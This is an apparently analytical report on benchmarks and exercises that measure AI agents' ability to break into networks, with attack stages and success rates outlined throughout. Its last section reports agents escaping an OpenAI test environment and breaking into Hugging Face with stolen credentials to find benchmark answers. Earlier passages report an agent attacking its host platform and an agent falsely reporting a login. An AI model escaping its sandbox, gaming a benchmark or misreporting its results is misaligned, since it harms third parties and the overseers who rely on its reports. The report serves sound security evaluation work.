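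No agent completed another route, which started at a company wiki. The wiki held a password for the firm's code repository, where an agent could read another program's source code and find a flaw in it. Agents took over the wiki server but failed to search the wiki systematically for passwords. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for security testing, failed in the same way. Real intruders routinely search documents, so a person working with the agent could probably have supplied the missing step.

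### Decoys, alarms and antivirus software

Several of the eight networks also include antivirus software or a program that quarantines suspicious files and stops processes, and some have an AI defender that reacts to failed logins and noisy scans. The agents repeatedly set off decoys designed to reveal intruders and left warnings in the logs. When antivirus software deleted one of their files, they could often alter it and regain access quickly.

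Liu and colleagues describe these outcomes without giving counts, so readers can't calculate a survival rate for the antivirus software or the share of attacks that raised an alarm. They also don't compare the same network with its defences on and off.

The scoring counts captured machines and deducts nothing for alarms, so an agent that sets off ten alarms while capturing five machines scores higher than one that captures four without setting off any. In a company where someone reads the alarms, the first agent might have lost its access after the first machine. The 31.7 per cent is probably too high for a well-monitored company, but it may be about right for one where nobody looks at the logs.

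An intruder also has to keep access after breaking in. Some machines in AgentCyberRange restart periodically, which can cut off an agent that relied on a temporary connection. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately tested whether agents can keep their access. Agents got limited access to a machine and a chance to set up a lasting way back in. The test then withdrew the original login, restarted services or rebooted the machine. Five models, using the same agent software and with three attempts per task, succeeded on 27.6 to 42.4 per cent of 203 tasks. The agents often wrote a suitable settings file but failed to make the system load it.

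With built-in security controls switched on, such as checks that reject unsigned files, success fell to between 5.5 and 13.3 per cent. This second test covers only 128 of the tasks, so dividing one range by the other would give at best a rough survival rate. The gap is still large, and it concerns a stage that target containers leave out. The gap matters less to an attacker who can finish before the next restart.

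### Flaws that nobody had planted

During the web tests, agents also found vulnerabilities that weren't on Liu and colleagues' list. Some had already been published, but others were new. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI that lets an attacker write files outside the intended folder and perhaps take control of the service. The researchers confirmed by hand that such findings worked.

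The agents got no credit for these discoveries because the grader compares the page they attacked with a list of known answers. The official scores therefore understate what the agents achieved, but Liu and colleagues don't give a total for the uncredited discoveries, so it is unclear by how much.

Finding one unknown flaw can matter more than exploiting many old CVEs. The ComfyUI flaw had no fix when GPT-5.5 found it, so updating the software would not have protected the owner. Such a flaw raises *r*, the chance of getting in by a route outside the test, even for well-maintained systems.

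### Several targets at once

An agent facing a network also has to decide where to spend its time. In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) put 40 web puzzles from hacking competitions on one virtual machine, each in its own container. The agents received no list of services or flaws. Gemini 3 Pro recovered 11 flags, and the other five models recovered between five and eight each. Four of the six models worked through all 40 services within their budget, so most of their failures came from not being able to exploit services they had already found.

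Most of the effort went to unsuccessful targets. When an agent made no progress, the system could replace it with a new one that received a summary of the previous attempts. In one setting that allowed up to ten agents per target, GPT-5.2 used an average of 1.2 agents on targets that the researchers counted as solved and 8.1 on dead ends, while Claude Opus 4.5 used 1.7 and 9.3. Giving each agent a larger budget did not reliably help. These averages come from a separate experiment that apparently defined "solved" more loosely, since at least 22 targets counted as solved for GPT-5.2, while the main results list seven correct flags.

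*CTFExplorer* tests the choice of targets less directly than its design suggests. The software queued every service it discovered and assigned a team of agents to each, so a model didn't have to decide which service to try first. Rani and colleagues also don't report how the same models scored on each puzzle alone, so readers can't tell how much the other 39 services lowered their scores.

Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Shell or Nothing*. They placed up to seven harmless services beside each of 30 vulnerable ones. With DeepSeek-V3, their own agent broke into 17 of 30 machines (57 per cent) when the vulnerable service was alone and 24 of 50 (48 per cent) when it ran beside seven harmless ones. With the small model Qwen3-30B, the agent's success rate rose from 40 to 72 per cent. This rise must be partly due to luck in the choice of machines, since harmless services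 can hardly help an attacker. An older agent, VulnBot, broke into fewer than 10 per cent of the machines with any model and did worst on those running the most services.

Mai and colleagues' agent had more than a thousand packaged exploits, so once it had identified the vulnerable service, it often only needed to choose the right package. Harmless neighbouring services are a minor problem for such an agent, which makes distraction a less likely explanation for the lower scores on groups of services in *PACEbench*.

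The models had more trouble with machines they couldn't reach directly. In two further tests, Rani and colleagues placed a service with a well-known old CVE in front of an internal service that outsiders couldn't reach. Every model found at least one of the five flags, but none found more than two. The models usually broke into the public service but stopped before making use of the internal one.

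### What these networks still lack

The machines in *RangeFactory* and AgentCyberRange are themselves Linux containers. Joining 20 of them adds routes and clutter, but they still get their kernel and some of their memory protections from the evaluator's host. A company normally has a mix of physical machines, virtual machines and rented cloud services.

Neither test includes Windows domains, in which one system manages the accounts for a whole organisation. This gap is serious if Sanabria is right that most compromised firms run Microsoft systems on flat networks. An intruder who steals a domain administrator's password may be able to log in to hundreds of machines without exploiting another CVE. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated attack tools, considers the practice network GOAD the closest to a real company of this kind. It also concludes that existing test networks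 are too small and static to support general claims about large organisations.

Liu and colleagues also leave out phishing, stolen cloud accounts and attacks through suppliers, which are all common routes of intrusion. Many intrusions begin by deceiving an employee, and even a perfect score on the study's web tasks would be little evidence of the ability to do that.

The planted routes bias the result in the opposite direction. In *RangeFactory*, every chain works because the researchers discarded those that didn't. When Jiang and colleagues combined vulnerabilities at random, an agent with full instructions could complete only 4 per cent of the chains. A real company doesn't arrange its flaws so that each one leads to the next, so an agent may compromise the first machine and be unable to go any further.

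But a company may have many possible routes. Suppose one vulnerable machine faces the internet and five more are on a flat network behind it. An intruder could pass through two of those five in 5 × 4 = 20 different orders. If each order had an independent 4 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − (1 − 0.04)²⁰ ≈ 0.56.

The orders share machines, so they aren't independent, and the agent would still have to find the one that works. The sum also leaves out reused passwords, which can connect machines that have no vulnerabilities. So even if random chains rarely succeed, there may still be a fairly high chance that a badly run network has some way through.

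Agents sometimes find such routes in the test equipment. In the experiments for *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an agent that couldn't reach its assigned targets began attacking the platform that hosted the simulated network. In one run, it read the instructions of an AI defender on the same host. These instructions contained administrator passwords for every managed machine. The researchers had to add rules to keep agents within the intended network. Companies wouldn't have that file, but many have a management server with equally powerful passwords. A network with one planned route doesn't test whether an agent would look for such a server.

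## Simulated company networks with endpoint protection and defenders

When an intruder logs in to the college's server as the administrator at 3 a.m., the server records the login, but the record helps only if software or a person acts on it before the intruder has finished. Evaluators have built some simulated networks with neither protective software nor an active defender, some with only the software, and a few with an active defender.

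### From a log entry to a response

If nobody monitors a network, its logs are useful only after an attack, for finding out what the intruder took. An agent attacking such a network can scan every machine and guess thousands of passwords without risk of a defender stopping it.

Endpoint protection software runs on each machine and automatically blocks activity that looks malicious, often within seconds, by deleting a file or ending a process. The attacker usually loses only that file or process. A stolen password still works, and the attacker can alter the file and try again, as agents did in AgentCyberRange. The software also has trouble stopping an attacker who uses a valid password and the administrators' own tools, because blocking those tools would stop the administrators too.

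Defenders who respond can do more damage to an attack. They can connect a failed login on one machine with a strange file on another, disable the account, cut off the machine and change the passwords, so the attacker may lose every foothold at once. But they need time. If an attack takes *T* hours, defenders notice it after *D* hours and contain it after another *C*, they stop it only when

*D* + *C* < *T*.

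A slow attack gives them a larger *T* to work with, while a quiet one makes *D* longer.

The risk of discovery also grows with the length of the attack. If each of *n* steps has an independent chance *a* of provoking a response that ends the attack, the chance of finishing undisturbed is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. With *a* at 5 per cent, a one-step attack gets through 95 per cent of the time, and a 32-step attack gets through

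0.95³² ≈ 0.19,

or 19 per cent of the time. The absence of defenders therefore matters little for a container test like the Tutor LMS one, where a single request does the damage, and a great deal for a test of a whole network.

### Attacks that nobody answers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent has to steal passwords, move between machines and work out how a program functions without its source code. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

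AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the complete runs. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

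The same model solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level single challenges. The challenges and the network test different things, so the gap between 73 and 30 per cent doesn't show exactly how much difficulty the extra machines add. The gap is consistent with the results in *RangeFactory*, where agents compromised the first machine far more often than the last.

AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalised for setting off alerts. With the 5 per cent risk per step used above, Mythos Preview's completion rate would fall from 30 per cent to about 6 per cent. But its progress had not levelled off at the limit of 100 million tokens (units of text that the model reads or writes), so an attacker who used more tokens would probably finish more often.

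Agents using an older model did much worse on a larger network. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the office network from a 2025 cyber defence exercise in Singapore. The network had 46 machines in four zones, including 30 Windows workstations. Each agent had three runs, which lasted between two and five and a half hours and ended when the test equipment failed.

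Neither agent moved from a first machine to a second. Cochise, an agent built for attacks on several machines, found possible flaws but never broke in, partly because it dismissed an exploit based on a version number without trying it. OpenHands, a general coding agent, broke in every time, using ready-made exploits for two published CVEs. Its connection then dropped eight times across the three runs. Each time, it repeated the exploit instead of setting up a more stable connection, and it searched only one internal part of the network for further targets.

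A container test built on either of those two CVEs would have recorded a success for OpenHands. Tung and colleagues attribute its later failure to poor judgement rather than to any defence, so adding defenders could only have made the result worse. Repeating a noisy exploit every time the connection drops would also give defenders several chances to notice it.

AEGIS, the system that Tung and colleagues then built, plans attacks for training exercises and has administrator access to every machine from the start, so its results don't show what an outsider could do. It first tries each exploit from a machine in the same zone as the target, so that no firewall between zones can interfere, and only then checks whether the exploit works as part of a route from outside. A container test combines these two checks. Human experts had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two such routes for the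 2025 exercise.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest network so far, Zero Energy, adds automatic blocking and removes the planted weaknesses. The institute built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network is meant to test whether a model can find and use an attack path that nobody planted.

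*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing Windows domains. *RangeFactory* and AgentCyberRange have no such domains. The company has separate forests for its corporate, management and research systems. A forest is the outermost boundary in Active Directory, and an administrator of one forest has no automatic rights in another. Other protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection.

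The agent starts on an attack machine with network access but no company account. It has to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator. Windows often accepts a hash, which is a scrambled form of a password, in place of the password, so whoever holds this one can take control of the domain's Windows machines. AISI gave the agents this objective and no further guidance.

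| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for a lot longer.

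Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of a high success rate, though not of a perfect one. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of solving all twelve. The 11 out of 11 is slightly weaker evidence because it excludes any run that stopped before reaching a result.

Zorz relays AISI's account of how the agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this on its earlier networks. In the formula *q* = *ps* + *r*, the term *ps* depends on a vulnerability that the evaluator chose in advance. Zero Energy has none, so the entire result comes from *r*, the routes that a container test leaves out, and no score on known CVEs would have predicted it.

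AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) treats the result as a rapid advance since April, when Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. That comparison can't show the rate of progress because the models come from different companies and were tested on different networks. However, OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on the network that both of the company's Astra models always solved.

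### What the agents in Zero Energy did not face

AISI lists many differences between Zero Energy and a real company, and several of them made the attack easier.

The endpoint protection could block an action automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts, so an agent could return to the same machine after every block. This is probably the most important omission when comparing the simulation with the best-defended companies, which have staff to read alerts at all hours. It matters less for the many organisations that install endpoint protection but seldom read its alerts.

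AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard. These use virtualisation to keep passwords and hashes in an isolated part of memory, where even an administrator can't normally read them. The machines in Zero Energy were already virtual, and the protections worked badly inside another layer of virtualisation. Without Credential Guard, an intruder who controls one machine can more easily steal the credentials of anyone logged in to it. Credential Guard doesn't protect the central account database on a domain controller, the server that checks logins, so it might have slowed an agent on its way to that server without securing the final hash.

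The Windows systems had no updates from September 2026 or later. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the software was at least ten weeks out of date. Many companies are little better, since Verizon's median time to fully fix a flaw under attack was 43 days. An organisation that patches within days would have closed some openings that Zero Energy may have left.

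A fault in the network's router let the agents fake connections that seemed to come from inside the company, so they could contact protected services and domain controllers directly. AISI had intended them to have to break into the internet-facing machines first. The result is therefore much better evidence about an attacker who already has some internal access than about one who starts from the open internet.

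The result still has some value despite the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same router to exploit and still failed, so reaching the internal services was not enough to win. The error was also accidental, and companies make the same kind of mistake. A government agency had reviewed the design, but a design review can't catch a mistake that someone makes later when configuring a router.

The goal was also narrow. Zero Energy ended when the agent had the hash, whereas a spy would still have to find the research files, copy them out of the company and perhaps stay for months. An agent with that hash could probably read most files in the research domain, but removing large amounts of data would give someone another chance to notice.

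Other differences could have changed the result in either direction. The network is small and entirely on-premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security. A cloud provider may detect an unusual login that a local server would accept, but a badly configured cloud account may let a stranger in. Zero Energy has no real users, so the agents could not deceive an employee. It also lacks the forgotten machines that accumulate in an old network, which waste an agent's time but tend to have the oldest software and the weakest passwords.

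AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result applies to attackers who can get around those safeguards. Members of the public using either Astra model would encounter refusals that these agents did not. AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve these scores. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

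In Zero Energy, careful configuration and automatic blocking did not stop the strongest agents once they could reach internal services. The results do not show whether the agents would have reached those services at a company with a correctly configured router, or whether a security team would have removed them from the network.

On the day AISI published, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which addresses all organisations, not only those with secrets like the fictional company's. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's main advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Both are sensible, and faster patching would reduce the gap left by Zero Energy's old updates. The simulation provides no evidence for exposing less, however, because the router fault let the agents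 skip the part of the network where it would have helped.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

The US contractor Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models, far more than AISI did. Each model attacked an Active Directory network, with and without a stolen employee password, and the firm repeated each test. Each model controlled an attack machine and entered one command at a time, with no supporting software. The firm divided an intrusion into seven stages, from scanning to control of the whole domain, and scored how far each model got. The table shows the eight highest scores for this part of the index.

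| Model | Intrusion score | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 86 | Control of the domain |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 56 | Control of the domain |
| Grok-4.5 | 55 | Control of the domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | Movement to other machines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | Theft of credentials |
| GLM-5.2 | 47 | Control of the domain |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 45 | Movement to other machines |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | Movement to other machines |

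Only Claude Mythos completed the attack without a stolen password. With one, it took over the domain in every attempt. If the score weights the two conditions equally and Mythos got full marks with the password, it scored about 72 out of 100 without it. Even the best model therefore probably failed some attempts from outside the network.

The furthest stage a model reaches can be misleading on its own. GLM-5.2 reached control of the domain but scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which never did, so GLM-5.2's success was probably occasional. Seventeen of the 18 models got into the network at least once, and about two thirds did so reliably without a password. Most of them failed at the later stages, as in the networks of linked containers.

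The published ranking, the Cyber Weapon Index, averages this score with a second score for finding flaws in compiled programs. Claude Mythos ranks first with 80, and Grok-4.5 ranks second with 49. The index is less useful than the first score alone for judging the risk to a company, because a model can do serious harm with stolen passwords without finding any new flaws.

Booz Allen's description of the network as "defended" may overstate its defenses. Intrusion sensors and security logs recorded what each model did, and the firm used these records to check the models' own reports of their actions. It doesn't describe anyone blocking an address or disabling an account in response. The scores are therefore more comparable to those from The Last Ones, where the agent faced no penalty for triggering alarms, than to scores from a test against a working security team.

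Some low scores may also reflect refusals. When the task called for stealth, OpenAI's general model declined to steal credentials or evade defences, while the company's security model carried out the same task. An attacker who rewords the request might get the general model to do more than it did in the test.

According to Booz Allen, an attack harness helped Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, rival Claude Mythos. If this was the Claude Sonnet 5 in the ranking, which scored 27 for intrusion alone, the harness closed most of a 59-point gap. Booz Allen gives no score for the combination and doesn't describe the harness in detail, so other evaluators can't check the size of the effect. The claim is plausible, since a harness can make an agent take steps that OpenHands neglected in Singapore, such as setting up a stable connection before exploring further.

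Booz Allen also reports that its "counter-AI" methods, which include feeding false information to an attacking agent, cut attackers' success by more than 95 per cent. Taken at face value, that would be a survival rate below 5 per cent, lower than the figure for Mythos Preview's exploits against memory protections. But the firm doesn't give the number of attempts or say which models it used. It also sells cyber services, so it benefits when its methods look effective.

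### An AI defender during the attack

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* gives the most direct comparison of the same networks with and without an active defender. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was also an AI agent, running on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on an organisation's own computers. The defender worked from a separate machine and had administrator passwords, a full description of the network and access to the monitoring software.

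The first experiments used two practice networks, with 6 and 30 machines, and stopped after an hour. The attacker had to collect a flag from each machine.

| Defender | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent guarding a single machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent in control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

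On the smaller network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but this hardly helped because the attacker broke into a second server through an identical flaw. The attacker then used stolen keys and the default password "ubuntu" to take four databases. Real companies have the same problem when they forget about copies of a program.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that single-machine defenders on the larger network prevented 30 to 40 per cent of captures, but these percentages include flags that the attacker failed to find even with no defender. Without a defender, the attacker captured 20 flags. Against the best single-machine defender it captured two fewer, a reduction of 10 per cent, and in one defended run it captured 21.

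On the 30-machine network, the defenders got their zeros by telling every machine's firewall to refuse all traffic. This made every server unreachable, much as disconnecting the network would have. A company that did this would have no working website or email. The scoring didn't account for the outage because the test didn't check whether legitimate users could still do their work, a check Yang and Hu did make for their restricted interfaces. One agent achieved the result for as little as $1.31.

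These defenders also won mostly by hardening the machines before the attacker arrived. They finished in 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker had needed at least 22 minutes to take its first flag on an undefended network. The experiments are good evidence that fast hardening works, but they hardly test whether a defender can detect an intruder and respond.

Two more realistic networks, from a company that runs professional cyber exercises, came closer to doing so. The first represents a technology company, the second a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had a 30-minute head start on both.

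| Network | Defender | Length of attack | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | About 48 h, over several sessions | All 15, and one more |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

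At the technology company, the Opus defender changed the passwords of the whole domain and blocked the attacker's address after thousands of login attempts. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, searched the records and found the commands the defender had used to set the new passwords, including one for a domain administrator. After about four and a half hours, the attacker had the password hashes of every account in the domain.

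Without the company's monitoring system, the attacker would have had no such record to steal. Like the firewalls and gateways discussed earlier, this protective product lowered the survival rate of some attacks but opened another route. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* analyses four experiments in this way, some with a defender and some without, and in three of them the attacker used the monitoring tools against the company.

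The smaller defender's results show that early detection helps little without a good response. It noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while the Opus defender took about two hours. (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* calls this ten times faster, but by these figures it was about six times faster.) The smaller defender then did not change any passwords, and after four hours it accidentally locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took as many machines as it did when there was no defender.

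On the network of two organisations, the Opus defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later by blocking the attacker's address. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in by faking addresses and tunnelling through a remote-access console, but failed.

### How much of the effect to credit to the defenders

The fair comparison is closer to a fall from three machines to none than from 16 to none, because the attacker had many more hours on the undefended network. In its first session there, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes, it took only three machines. The defended runs ended after 4 hours 39 minutes and 6 hours 53 minutes because the attacker had stopped making progress.

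The run with alias2-mini makes even that uncertain. This defender put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attack, but the attacker still took nothing. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* attributes this to strong passwords and limits on repeated logins that were there from the start. Since the attacker could fail without an effective defender, one failed run against the Opus defender can't show how much that defender contributed.

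The result at the technology company has a similar weakness. In an earlier undefended session there, the attacker also took only six machines, partly because several workstations crashed. Each defended condition had a single run, and agents vary a good deal from run to run. The abstract's claim that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent leaves out the less favourable cases, such as the smaller model's defence of the technology company.

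*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* warns that it probably overestimates detection. The researchers told the attacker to work slowly and quietly, but it scanned widely and guessed passwords in bulk anyway. On the two-organisation network, this produced 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, which a defender could hardly miss. An intruder who logs in once with a stolen password may produce no alert that stands out from ordinary staff activity.

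The attacker was also far from the strongest model available by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average, and nobody has published a test of the Astra models against a defender who responds. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that such tests will stay difficult as models improve, because the defenders will improve too. That is true only if companies can use AI for defense as freely as attackers can use it to attack.

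At the undefended technology company, the attacker moved from one machine to the next using only default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, and never exploited a software flaw to do so. Containers that each had one CVE and a random password would have tested none of the skills the attacker used there.

### Whether a response would come in time

The run times from Zero Energy give a rough idea of how quickly a security team would have to respond. An attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday and took GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours would end just before 9:30 on Saturday morning. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, it would end on Sunday afternoon. A company whose staff read alerts only on weekdays would not discover either attack until Monday, however good its monitoring software was.

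A team on duty all weekend would have a fair chance of stopping the attack if it noticed it at all. The Opus defender took 48 minutes to detect and contain its attacker on the network of two organisations, less than a sixth of the time of the fastest Zero Energy run. But that attacker was noisy, and at the technology company the same model took two hours to notice the attack and never contained it.

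Companies may also hesitate to let software respond to attacks by itself. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. The experiments above give good reason for caution, since one defender made 30 servers unreachable and another locked itself out. An attacker loses little by crashing a few machines, but a hospital may accept some risk of intrusion rather than use a defender that could shut down its records.

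A compromise is to let the AI investigate and have a person approve each drastic step. If approval takes an hour at night, the 48 minutes become 108, still well under the 5 hours and 18 minutes that the fastest Zero Energy run took. The delay would matter more against a quiet intruder whom the defender notices only in the last hour.

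## Agents on live systems: authorised tests and real intrusions

On a network that people use, even the routine steps of an attack can do damage. A large scan can slow the network much as a deliberate overload would, and a clumsy SQL injection can delete a table. Few owners therefore allow such tests, and those who allow them restrict what the agent may try. Criminals and spies ignore such restrictions, but they don't publish their records. Even so, authorised tests and real intrusions both involve real settings, real passwords and forgotten machines, which evaluators find hard to imitate.

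### Professionals and agents on a university network

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents attacked the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, seven of which were open to the internet. Each human and agent received a student-level account, which an outsider would have had to steal.

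The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month, set deadlines for fixing them and required firewalls on individual machines. Even so, all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access, although the researchers had asked for only about ten hours of work. Together they found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two people noticed. In the formula *q* = *ps* + *r*, *r* is evidently large for a skilled person on a network of this size, because they can choose among 8,000 machines and don't need any particular CVE to work.

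The researchers also built their own agent software, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model delegates work to other models and a separate step checks each finding before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mix of models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. The score in the table rises with the severity of a flaw and the skill needed to find and exploit it.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
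|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Ranked by number of valid findings, it would have come third, with nine. It cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour mentioned in the study's summary is the cost of the GPT-5 version, which came seventh.

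Three rows of the table use the same model with different agent software, and their scores range from 19.4 to 53.2. The researchers also ran GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges with isolated targets, where it solved 48.6 per cent with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a difference they attributed to chance. The two agents were therefore about equal on isolated targets, but ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent on the live network. ARTEMIS keeps notes, divides up the work and can run for many hours, none of which helps much with a single small target. CyAgent stopped in under two hours, and Codex in under 20 minutes. Each set-up had only one run on the university network, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result supports Booz Allen's argument that testing the bare model can miss what better software adds.

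The live network also exposed false reports of success, a weakness that a container with an automatic grader can hide. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server had returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. An attacker who has to check every claimed break-in by hand loses part of the advantage of using an agent.

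ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces too. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through an unprotected remote console that runs in a web browser. ARTEMIS found the console but only reported some minor faults in its settings and moved on. However, the professionals gave up on an old server because its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open the page. ARTEMIS connected from the command line, ignored the encryption warning and exploited a flaw that no human had found. A freshly built container would rarely reproduce a server that old.

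In a follow-up, the GPT-5 version looked for four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each of them at one or more hint levels, but only one of the four when it knew only the machine's name. Its main obstacle was therefore finding the flaws, whereas GPT-5.5 in AgentCyberRange failed on most flaws even when it knew the page and the type of flaw. The flaws themselves may explain the difference, since an open console takes little skill to use once noticed.

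The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that would normally have been blocked. This in effect fixed *s*, the survival rate, close to one, so the study can't show how many findings the university's normal defences would have prevented. The rules also prohibited disruption and attempts to deceive staff. An attacker who ignored those rules would have had more ways in but would also have faced active defences.

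### Owners who searched their own systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided the risk to users by attacking a copy of its research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from July 2026, describes a two-week search for flaws in the platform's staging version, a separate copy on which engineers try out changes. The staging version contained no real data, but its defences and detection systems exactly matched those of the production version, and the flaws applied to both.

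The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access, which a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen laptop might also have. One model found a five-step route to other users' work and data, for less than £150 in model charges. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The route depended on a mistake in how the platform separated its users, which could have existed even if every program involved was fully up to date.

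A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged repeated attempts to take on other identities and some unexpected traffic. AISI doesn't report whether those alerts came early enough for anyone to stop the attack, and nobody was trying to stop it because the exercise was a search for faults. For an organisation with only the basic product, *s* would have been close to one, even though the organisation might reasonably have considered its systems monitored.

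AISI also had models read the platform's source code. This method was the easiest to start, and it produced the most reports of serious flaws and the most false alarms. Many of the reported flaws were impossible to exploit in practice, or another part of the system already dealt with them. The institute's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method took more human time than any other. Judging a piece of code without considering the rest of the system is much the same mistake as treating a container score as a measure of risk to the whole system.

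The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a larger exercise of the second kind. Teams from nine UK government organisations spent a month using AI models to scan their publicly available code. They identified 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical weaknesses that could let an attacker bypass a login or run commands, all of which the organisations fixed. Others were already known and offset by protections elsewhere. The case study doesn't give the number in each group, so the 407 findings are possible problems, not a count of working attacks.

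One critical flaw was in the automated system that builds and tests the code for an important digital service. A stranger could write a specially structured comment on a proposed code change, and the build system would run part of the comment as a command. An attacker might then have stolen the system's credentials and altered the service's code. A container with the finished service would not include the build system, so an agent could have failed every attack on the container even though the service was still vulnerable through its build system.

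The agents in this exercise read code and did not attack running systems. The code was public, but the Government Cyber Coordination Centre found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. This is only mildly reassuring, because exploitation can leave few traces and, until recently, searching so much code would have taken an attacker many hours of expert work.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

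In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known bugs. According to OpenAI's technical report, they inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the tasks and went looking for them. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products.

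| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 (Saturday) | Agents read files on a production machine, then run commands on it |
| 12 | Agents gain high-level access in several clusters, which are groups of jointly managed machines |
| 13 | Last recorded action against Hugging Face |
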